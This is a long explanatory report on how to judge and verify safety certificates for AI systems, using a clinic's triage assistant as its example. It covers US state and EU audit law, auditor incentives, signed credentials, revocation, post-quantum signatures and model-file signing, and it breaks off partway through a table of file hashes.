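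The agency must publish its criteria, but the law doesn't require it to publish a list of the IVOs it has designated or the systems they have assessed. It may well publish a list of IVOs anyway. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its standards, methods and funding, redacted where necessary, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for systems that met California's legal requirements and an "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceeded them. A user could have learned something about the system itself from a certificate against the advanced standard. The legislature dropped the commission and its standards in late August.

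AB 1405 does create a register of auditors. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency will publish each registered auditor's name, registration number and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any accreditations it holds, and its standard operating procedure, excluding trade secrets. An auditor has 90 days to report a change that makes its entry materially wrong. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

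From 2029, nobody may offer or sell a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with California law. A firm that sells a general "safe AI" badge without mentioning California law appears to fall outside this definition. A missing registration number therefore will not by itself show that an issuer is dishonest, and sellers of worthless badges may never have to register.

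The auditor must show its number in advertising for its services, where the clinic's vendor would see it. The law doesn't require the number on a badge, but the clinic can ask the vendor for it. The clinic should ask for the audit report at the same time, because the report goes to the audited company and not to the register. AB 1405 requires the report to state the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, any matters within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor also signs and dates a statement that it followed the law's requirements.

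Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The law's audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The clinic's vendor is almost certainly too small, but the company that built the underlying model may qualify.

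From 2028, such a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, and to describe any material deviations as well as the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which an insurer's software agent could read.

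The audit is of limited use to the clinic for two reasons. First, it concerns "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, in one of a few ways such as help with a biological weapon. A missed heart attack falls far outside that definition. Second, the developer publishes the report on its own website, which the third step of the procedure is meant to avoid. The developer must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Act exempts the unredacted report from freedom-of-information requests but doesn't list the redacted copy among the exemptions, so a buyer might be able to obtain the state's copy and compare it with the one on the website.

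Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, which the governor approved in April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026), requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework.

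### The dispute over state-approved auditors

The strongest organised opposition to SB 813 came from software companies. Two weeks before the signing, the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, wrote to the bill's author that it welcomed the removal of the commission but still opposed the bill.

The group's first objection was that the law comes too early. California has not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should examine, and methods are still developing. A state designation could lock in today's methods. The group also thought the criteria for auditors were too weak, since the law does not require experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation or validated methods. It would rather have California build on international standards and existing accreditation. Finally, it doubted that audits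 would stay voluntary. Under SB 813, whether a company had an audit is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI, so companies may feel they have to buy one to protect themselves.

Supporters answer the criticism that the law is premature by pointing to the risk of waiting. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from his office, Senator Jerry McNerney says that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. The law partly addresses the critics' concerns about international standards by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept work that a company has already done to meet similar requirements.

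The main reply to doubts about credibility is a comparison with accounting. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the legislation, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that audit firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they sign, and that one fraud can ruin them. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books.

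This example offers limited reassurance, because the punishment came after investors had lost their money and depended on the fraud becoming public. If the clinic's assistant misses a heart attack, the patient's family may never learn that an AI system was involved, in which case the auditor's reputation will survive. Concern for reputation probably has more effect on auditors of large developers, whose failures make the news, than on auditors of small products.

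For someone relying on a certificate, the objection about competence matters most, and SB 813 does not resolve it. The agency could require accreditation when it writes the criteria, which would make an IVO designation worth looking for. If it requires only a statement of methods and a list of staff, the designation will show little more than that the organization completed an application.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has nearly the opposite worry from the software companies. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. In a companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the group accepts that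 outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but agrees with the software industry that assessing AI systems is still an open technical and policy challenge.

### CE marking and the EU database

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to carry a CE marking, which is the provider's declaration that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. According to the Act's own explanation, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129*, a system built into a physical product needs a physical mark, and one that exists only in digital form should have a digital mark.

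The European Commission's *Article 48* requires the digital CE marking to be easy for users to reach from the interface, through a machine-readable code or by other electronic means. On the clinic's assistant, it might be a small "CE" in the corner of the chat window.

Anyone can copy the letters CE, so the identification number after them is more useful for checking who assessed the system. This number must appear if a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products under EU law, took part in the procedure. A buyer can look up the number in NANDO, the European Commission's public list of notified bodies, to see who the body is and which products it may assess. If the mark has no number, the provider most likely assessed the system itself.

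Self-assessment is the usual case for stand-alone AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 43*, in the wording from before the 2026 amendments, sends the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act down different routes:

- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider must use a notified body unless it has fully applied the official technical standards or specifications. If it has, it may choose to assess itself.
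- For the other uses on the list, including education, employment and credit, the provider assesses itself.
- AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that the product law requires, often with a notified body.

Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients. A vendor whose assistant fell under that entry alone could put a CE marking on it without outside testing. If the assistant also counted as a medical device, a notified body might have to examine it, depending on the device's risk. The CE marking on the same green-badge product could therefore rest on very different evidence.

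EU law is stricter than the voluntary schemes about later changes to a system. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. But the provider of a self-assessed system is also the first to judge whether a modification was substantial.

The Act also sets up a public EU database in which providers register their high-risk systems. As originally adopted, the Act requires each entry to give the provider, the system's name and intended purpose, whether it is still on the market, and the number and expiry date of any notified body's certificate. This is close to an ideal lookup for a buyer, because it covers the specific system and the seller doesn't run the website. But the seller does supply the information, and some entries will mean less than they seem to. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider that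 decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, must still register it. The clinic could therefore find the assistant in the database even though its vendor had decided that the high-risk rules did not apply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these obligations, citing delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up national assessment arrangements. Obligations for the uses in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

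Even after those dates, a missing CE marking will be hard to interpret, because an older assistant could lawfully run without one for years. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems that reach the market before December 2027 come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030. For now, a badge reading "EU AI Act certified" deserves suspicion, since the high-risk requirements do not yet apply and many of the standards for testing compliance are unfinished.

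### Who pays the assessor

The vendor usually pays for its own assessment, and the new laws allow this. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The Illinois law has the same ban and also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work and bars an individual auditor from negotiating for a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred such jobs for 12 months afterwards.

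These rules prevent the most blatant arrangement, in which the vendor pays the auditor only if the system passes. But the vendor can still choose the auditor, so auditors face the same pressure to win repeat business that Zeltser saw in AIUC-1.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported many factories as just inside the legal limit when their true emissions were above it. Auditors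 in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and those factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than a chatbot's safety. Still, the experiment suggests that a buyer looking at an AI certificate should ask who picked the auditor and whether anyone repeats a sample of the auditor's tests.

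### Who applies for certificates

An honest, accredited issuer can still produce a misleading certificate if the wrong companies apply for it. Economists call this adverse selection. A hospital software company with a long record may see no need for a certificate, while an unknown vendor with a doubtful product has a lot to gain from one. If the assessment is easy to pass, doubtful vendors will fill the register.

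A simple example shows how much the issuer matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe. Under a strict scheme, 30% of the unsafe systems and 60% of the safe ones hold the certificate. Under a lax scheme, 60% of the unsafe systems and 30% of the safe ones hold it.

| | Unsafe, certified | Safe, certified | Risk with certificate | Risk without certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scheme | 30 | 540 | 30 / 570 = 5% | 70 / 430 = 16% |
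| Lax scheme | 60 | 270 | 60 / 330 = 18% | 40 / 670 = 6% |

Under the strict scheme, a certificate cuts the risk from 10% to about 5%. Under the lax scheme, it raises the risk to 18%, so a patient would do better to pick an assistant without a certificate. The two certificates could look identical, but they differ in the ratio between the two shares.

Benjamin Edelman, an economist who studied online fraud, found the second pattern in real seals. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), he examined websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. He judged sites by ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically, for example by downloading their software and by giving them email addresses to see how much spam arrived. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other popular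 sites. An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, slightly worse than in the lax scheme above.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies, so a site could send a lot of spam without breaking the seal's promise, but visitors who saw the word "trust" were unlikely to realize this. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which makes it less likely that the explanation was TRUSTe having more customers in risky lines of business. By contrast, sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more thoroughly, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

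In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had not done the yearly reviews it promised in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, while its website said it reviewed every certified site each year. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled and agreed to pay $200,000.

Someone could repeat Edelman's comparison for AI certificates by counting serious failures among certified and uncertified systems of the same kind. Until then, the clinic can ask an issuer how many applicants it turned away last year and how many certificates it withdrew. Few refusals don't necessarily mean lax checks in schemes such as AIUC-1, where the issuer helps vendors fix problems before the final audit. In that case, the clinic should ask what its own vendor had to fix.

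## Checking that the certificate is genuine and still valid

Suppose the clinic's vendor has a certificate from a strict, accredited issuer, and it arrives as a PDF. Anyone with a PDF editor can change "scheduling" to "scheduling and triage" or make the expiry date a year later. The clinic's manager can catch this by comparing the PDF with the issuer's register. For software to make this comparison for every patient, the issuer has to publish the certificate as data in a fixed format and sign it.

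### The fields of a signed certificate

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, has a general format for signed statements, the verifiable credential. Its uses include digital driving licences and university degrees. Version 2.0 became a full standard in May 2025, as Biometric Update reported in *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. According to a W3C overview, the format has standard fields, such as the issuer and the start date, and developers can define their own for particular kinds of credential.

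A safety certificate for the clinic's assistant might contain the following:

| Field | Example | W3C name |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Example Assurance Ltd | issuer |
| System identifier | Example Booking Agent 4.2, at clinic.example | credentialSubject |
| Hash of what the issuer assessed | 64 characters | To be defined |
| Standard and version | Example Triage Standard 2.1 | To be defined |
| Scope | Booking and triage, adults, in English | To be defined |
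| Dates of the assessment | 2–13 November 2026 | To be defined |
| Valid from, valid until | 16 November 2026, 15 November 2027 | validFrom, validUntil |
| Status address | A web address and the number 70,412 | credentialStatus |
| Signature | The signature, its algorithm and the key used | proof |

Issuers would have to agree on the undefined fields. If one issuer writes "scope" and another "intended use", an insurer's booking agent cannot compare their certificates.

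The hash takes the most thought because an AI system has several parts. The issuer could hash each part it assessed (weights, system prompt, tool list, filter settings), put the results in a list, and hash the list. A change to any part would then change the final value. But many vendors rent their model from another company and never hold the weights. They can list only the model's advertised name and version in place of the weights, so the hash would not change if that company substituted a different model under the same name and version.

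### Validating it step by step

A program that receives this certificate should run these checks in order:

1. Find the issuer on the relying party's own list of accepted issuers, and take the public key from that list. This catches an invented issuer.
2. Verify the signature with that key. This catches any alteration, down to one digit of a date.
3. Compare the validity dates with today's date. This catches an expired certificate. Correct formatting is no guide here, since the W3C rules that Blockcerts quotes in its compliance report allow an end date in the past.
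4. Look up the certificate's status. This catches revocation, that is, withdrawal before the expiry date.
5. Compare the system identifier with the service in use. This catches a genuine certificate that somebody copied from another product.
6. Compare the hash with evidence from the running system. This catches changes since the assessment, but the evidence is hard to get for a remote service.
7. Compare the standard and scope with what the user wants to do. This catches a booking certificate on a triage assistant.

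A program has to check the certificate's signature before looking up its status. Until the signature check passes, a forger could have written every field, including the status address, so the program might contact the forger's own server, which would report that the certificate is valid.

A certificate can pass every step and still contain false information. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), "verifiable" means that someone can check who made the claims and whether they are current, after which the relying party applies its own rules. If Example Assurance mistyped a result of 89 out of 100 as 99, the certificate's signature would still be valid.

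### What one compromised issuer can do

Browsers around the world accepted web certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs DigiNotar's collapse. An intruder entered the outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the forgeries it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the breach.

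DigiNotar had missed a forged certificate for google.com. Attackers used it to pose as Google and intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar revoked the certificate only after someone posted it publicly on 28 August.

The investigators identified 531 forged certificates but could not tell whether there were more. The intruder had compromised all eight signing servers, which held most of the logs, and had tampered with the logs there. Some forgeries might have matched genuine certificates in everything but the key. Since nobody could reliably tell genuine certificates from forged ones, every certificate from those servers had to be discarded, and software makers had to remove DigiNotar's authorities from their trust lists. The company went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises it for not reporting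 the attack immediately.

If someone stole the private key of an organization that issues AI safety certificates, the thief could sign a certificate for any system and give it any date. Users therefore could not rely on a certificate just because it was dated before the theft. Honest vendors would lose their certificates too.

DigiNotar's status service did not help the victims either. Browsers checked the forged google.com certificate against it from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group. A service that only keeps a list of revoked certificates will pass a forgery that nobody has revoked. A service that confirms only certificates in the issuer's own records is safer. DigiNotar switched to this method on 1 September, which in effect revoked all the remaining forgeries.

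### A public log of certificates

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency after the DigiNotar breach. It puts web certificates in public logs that anyone can search. Chrome and Safari reject a publicly issued certificate unless it comes with signed promises from recognised logs to include it. An intruder with a stolen signing key therefore has to get a forged certificate logged for these browsers to accept it, which lets the victim find it. Had this rule been in force then, Google could have found the forged google.com certificate by searching the logs for its own name.

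The log has to be append-only, meaning that its operator cannot quietly delete or alter an entry. A Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes, makes this checkable. Take a log of four certificates, A to D, where "+" means placing two values end to end:

left = H( H(A) + H(B) )

right = H( H(C) + H(D) )

root = H( left + right )

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends two values, H(D) and left. The patient's phone computes H(C) from the certificate it already has, combines it with H(D) to get right, and combines left with right to get the root. If the result equals the published root, C is in the log. To fake this result, a cheating operator would have to find different inputs with the same hash.

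This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays small because each level of the tree halves the number of candidates. A log of one million certificates has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. The proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds only 32 bytes. A related proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. Sigstore, a project for signing software, uses the same kind of log.

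A log would also help with disputes over AI certificates. If a patient came to harm and the issuer then reissued the certificate without the word "triage", the original would still be in the log. Logged certificates would be harder to backdate, because anyone who had kept an earlier root could show that the certificate was not in the log at that time.

A log cannot stop an issuer from signing a bad certificate or a patient from relying on it before anyone notices. Somebody has to read the log, and a small vendor may not have staff for this, as Google does. A dishonest operator could also show patients one version of the log and monitors another. To detect this, users and monitors have to compare roots or have independent witnesses sign them. The log also records a certificate awarded after a careless audit in the same way as any other.

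### Finding out about a withdrawal

Browsers have two traditional ways to check whether a certificate authority has revoked a certificate. They can download a list of revoked certificates, which may be large and out of date, or query the authority about one certificate using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

If the status server didn't reply to the query within a few seconds, most browsers loaded the page anyway. An attacker who can intercept a user's connection can usually block the status query as well, so the check tended to work only for users who were not under attack. Browser makers chose this lenient rule because, under a strict one, a fault in one authority's status server would have made every website with that authority's certificates unreachable.

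The queries were also slow. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) notes that a page with content from many domains might have to wait for dozens of queries.

Status queries also revealed which sites people were visiting. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could estimate the number of DigiNotar's victims because the status server had recorded queries about the forged certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. With similar records, an issuer of AI certificates could see that someone at a particular address had opened a fertility clinic's assistant, and when. Let's Encrypt shut down its query service in August 2025, largely for privacy reasons, and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

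A compressed list avoids most of these problems. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024) assigns every certificate a position in a long row of bits, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. In the example above, the clinic's certificate is number 70,412. The default list has 131,072 positions and takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes compressed if only a handful of certificates are revoked. The patient's phone downloads the whole list and reads the one bit it needs, so the issuer cannot see which certificate she is checking.

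This protects her only if many active certificates share the list. Hardman (2025), in a message to a W3C mailing list, discusses how an issuer could cheat by putting a single active certificate in each list, so that a download identifies the certificate. Protection can also weaken by accident if most of the certificates in a list expire long before the rest. A simpler problem may be that there are so few AI safety certificates. An issuer with 40 customers can hide a patient's choice among 40 services at best, and if all 40 are psychiatric clinics, the download still reveals that the patient is dealing with a psychiatric clinic.

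The clinic's server can also request a fresh signed status statement from the issuer and send it to each patient along with the certificate, a practice known on the web as stapling. The patient's phone then never has to contact the issuer. However, the phone has to treat a missing statement as a failed check, because a clinic whose certificate had been revoked could stop sending one.

| Method | Main weakness | What the issuer learns about the user |
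|---|---|---|
| Full revocation list | Can be large, and out of date between editions | That someone downloaded the list |
| Live query | Slow, and often ignored when no reply comes | Which certificate the user is checking |
| Statement passed on by the service | Useless if users accept its absence | Nothing |
| Compressed list | Out of date between editions | Which list, but not which entry |
| Short lifetime | Frequent renewal, and trouble if the issuer is offline | Nothing |

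### Short lifetimes

Short-lived certificates need to be revoked less often. In April 2025, the members of the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates in stages, from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported the change. According to the ballot, a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable after that, and services for checking whether a certificate has been revoked do not protect users adequately at the internet's present scale.

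The table uses dates from *Shorter certificates are coming*, by the security writer Scott Helme. The last column shows how long, on average, a certificate would stay valid after something went wrong if nobody could revoke it.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average false trust without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
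| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

A fault that arises at a random moment is as likely to come early in a certificate's life as late, so the period of false trust averages half the certificate's lifetime. That would be six months for a one-year safety certificate and 3.5 days for a one-week certificate.

But this assumes that the issuer discovers the fault before it renews the certificate. With AIUC-1's quarterly tests, the issuer learns of a fault after about 45 days on average, provided the next test catches it. With one-week certificates, users would wrongly trust the system for about 49 days. Testing twice as often would cut that by about 23 days, compared with only three for switching to one-day certificates, so once certificates last a week, the money is better spent on more frequent tests.

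### Can anyone renew an audit every week?

A full audit usually takes longer than a week, so nobody can repeat one weekly. Instead, an issuer can each week renew a short signed status statement that refers to the longer-lived certificate.

The rules for web certificates already set different time limits for different checks. By 2029, a certificate authority will have to confirm control of a domain within the 10 days before it issues a certificate, but it may reuse other identity information, such as the company's legal details, for 398 days. Both limits reflect how quickly the facts can change and how much work they take to check.

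For the clinic's assistant, the weekly statement could say that the vendor has declared the release and its instructions unchanged, that a short set of automated tests has passed, and that the issuer has no unresolved reports of a serious failure. If the issuer's server just signed the statement on a timer, a recent date would show only that nobody had withdrawn the certificate, which is still more than a PDF shows.

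Weekly statements also make every customer depend on the issuer's server. If it is offline when they expire, all of its certified systems appear uncertified at once. The usual protection is to renew early, for example by collecting a new seven-day statement every day, which allows for an outage of about six days. But early renewal makes withdrawal slower. When the issuer stops signing, the clinic still has a statement with six or seven days left, instead of an average of 3.5. I expect most issuers to accept this delay, but an assistant that handles chest pain might justify a shorter period.

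### Replacing the signature algorithm

All of these checks work only if nobody can forge the issuer's signature. With RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can sign as the issuer.

Longer keys make the primes harder to find. Standards bodies have retired 1,024-bit keys as too weak, and web certificates that use RSA now have keys of at least 2,048 bits. For the best publicly known method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

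exp( 1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

By this formula, a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work to break as a 1,024-bit key. A better method could reduce that difference, and a large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the shorter kind that many websites now use. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand such a computer.

On 2 December 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum methods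 faster. NSA guidance offers 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

The next day, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition. It will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. But NIST did not name the affected algorithms in its statement either, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

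Specialists disagree about the reason for the warnings. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA tells operators to look for them while still permitting larger curves and RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, since earlier NSA guidance already excluded the smaller curves. This matters for safety certificates because W3C's standard signature methods for credentials include two of these curves, P-256 and Ed25519. Both recommend moving to ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. An issuer that is only now designing its certificates has little reason to wait.

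ML-DSA may eventually need replacing too. In July 2026, an Anthropic model took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could be used to forge signatures under HAWK-256, a candidate for a future NIST standard. No deployed system used HAWK-256, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). In November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the family of mathematical problems behind ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack requires far too much computation to threaten the standard, but expects it to improve. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends continuing the transition and building systems that let people replace individual methods quickly.

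Moving safety certificates to a new signature algorithm takes some planning. The signature field specifies the algorithm, but the relying party's software should have its own list of acceptable algorithms, or a forger could specify a broken one. During a transition, the issuer can sign each certificate twice, once with the old method and once with the new. Software that accepts either signature is only as secure as the weaker method, so it should require both as soon as it can. Re-signing takes little work because the issuer doesn't have to repeat the audit.

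Size is a small complication. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, and an ML-DSA signature takes between 2,420 and 4,627. The largest QR code holds just under 3,000 bytes, so a code on the clinic's wall would probably have to link to the certificate instead of containing it.

The relying party also has to remove the issuer's old key from its list. As Hurst explains for web certificates, adding a new root key does not protect software that still trusts the old one. If the patient's phone accepts both keys, a forger who has broken the old algorithm can sign certificates with the old key, and the phone will accept them.

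## Matching a certificate to a model you run yourself

The hash in a safety certificate is easiest to use when the relying party has the model's files. Suppose the clinic's vendor installs the assistant on the clinic's server, using a model whose weights anyone can download. The clinic's technician can then compare the installed files with the files the issuer assessed. The patient still can't make this comparison because she sees only the chat window.

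The technician needs the safety certificate and a manifest, which is a signed list of the model's files with a hash for each:

1. Download the manifest and its signature from the model's publisher.
2. Verify the signature, and check that the signer is the expected publisher.
3. Compute the hash of every file on the disk and compare it with the list. Look for missing and extra files as well.
4. Verify the safety certificate, then compare the hash in it with the hash of the list.

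The first three steps confirm that the clinic has the publisher's model, and the last confirms that the issuer assessed the same files. If the certificate gives only a name and a release number, the technician has to assume that the issuer tested a genuine copy.

Computing the hashes is quick. A server that hashes one gigabyte per second can process a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, or 140 gigabytes, in under two and a half minutes. Agreeing on the format is harder. If the issuer lists the files in a different order from the publisher, the hash of the list changes even though every file is the same.

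### Borrowing from software signing

Computers already make a similar check when someone opens a downloaded app. For Mac apps, the developer signs the app with a certificate from Apple, then sends the app to Apple, which scans it for malicious code and issues a ticket if it finds none. Apple calls this notarisation. When the user first opens the app, macOS automatically checks the signature and the ticket, and normally blocks the app if either is missing. Operating systems do not yet do this for model files.

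Developers traditionally sign with keys that they have to protect for years. The signing project Sigstore avoids this. A publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links this identity to a new key. The publisher's software signs the files, records the signature in a public log and throws the key away. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, anyone who checks the signature later relies on the log entry or a timestamp to confirm that the files were signed within those ten minutes.

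The technician therefore looks for a name she recognises instead of a key. But a thief who takes over the publisher's login can sign under that name. Chainguard, a software security company, found a flaw that let someone with one stolen login token keep signing forever. It reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. A clinic with an older copy of the checking software should update it.

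A signed build record states how a file was produced and helps show whether it was the right file to begin with. A hash alone cannot show this, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. The usual format is in-toto, and the SLSA framework sets out what the record should contain. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record includes who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components that went in.

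A release can carry such a record and still contain malicious code. In December 2024, attackers got malicious code into releases from Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The first bad releases came out of the company's real release process and carried valid records, according to Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*. The attackers then used a stolen password-like token to upload a later batch, which had no records. The difference helped investigators work out what had happened, but a user who accepted every release with a valid record would have installed the first batch.

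The common format for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file in the model, with one signature over the whole manifest. The signature is a separate file, so signing a model doesn't require repackaging it. The manifest can include the weights, the settings, the training data and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.

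OMS works with Sigstore, with ordinary certificates and with certificates that signers issue to themselves. This flexibility makes it easier to adopt, but users can't tell who signed a model from the label "signed with OMS" alone.

### Who signs models in 2026

| Publisher or platform | What its documentation offers | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC Catalog | A signature on every model published there | NVIDIA published these files |
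| IBM's Granite models | Signatures through Sigstore, labelled experimental | Someone with IBM's Granite signing identity signed these files |
| Hugging Face | An option for uploaders to sign their changes | The holder of a key on that account made the change |
| Kaggle | A prototype, described in 2025, that signs at upload | That account uploaded these files |

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the fullest instructions. The user finds out which version of the model the software has selected, then downloads the files, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate. One command compares them and reports an error if anything differs. The example is a Llama model, which Meta built. NVIDIA's signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, so the user has to trust that NVIDIA got the right files from Meta.

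IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users to specify an IBM email address as the expected signer and warns them not to add, remove or change any files before the check. IBM also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Granite. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, the certificate covers the management system, so it is not evidence that anyone assessed the signed files.

On Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, signing is optional. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that when an uploader signs a change, a "Verified" badge appears next to it. Users can easily mistake this badge for a verdict on the model, but the site does scan uploads for malware. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PyTorch Hub, another source of models, documents no security measures.

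Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, tried a more convenient approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload a model as usual, the site signs it with their account identity in the background, and visitors see a "signed" status. Users can also repeat the check themselves, and the clinic should do so, because otherwise it is relying only on the status the site displays.

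Few users probably do this. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers such as NVIDIA do sign their models, but that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still manual. One exception is a component that Red Hat ships with its signing product, which can verify a model before the program that needs it starts. For the clinic, checking at every start would be much better than checking only at installation, since somebody could change a file after it was installed.

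### When the hashes do not match

Suppose the clinic's model has 8 billion weights in three files totalling 16 gigabytes. It also has a tokenizer and a chat template, which is a small file that puts each message into the layout the model expects. The table shows the first four characters of each hash after three different changes. All the hashes are invented.

| File | Signed list | One file replaced | Quantised | Fine-tuned |
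|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 9f31 | 9f31 | Absent | 5e90 |
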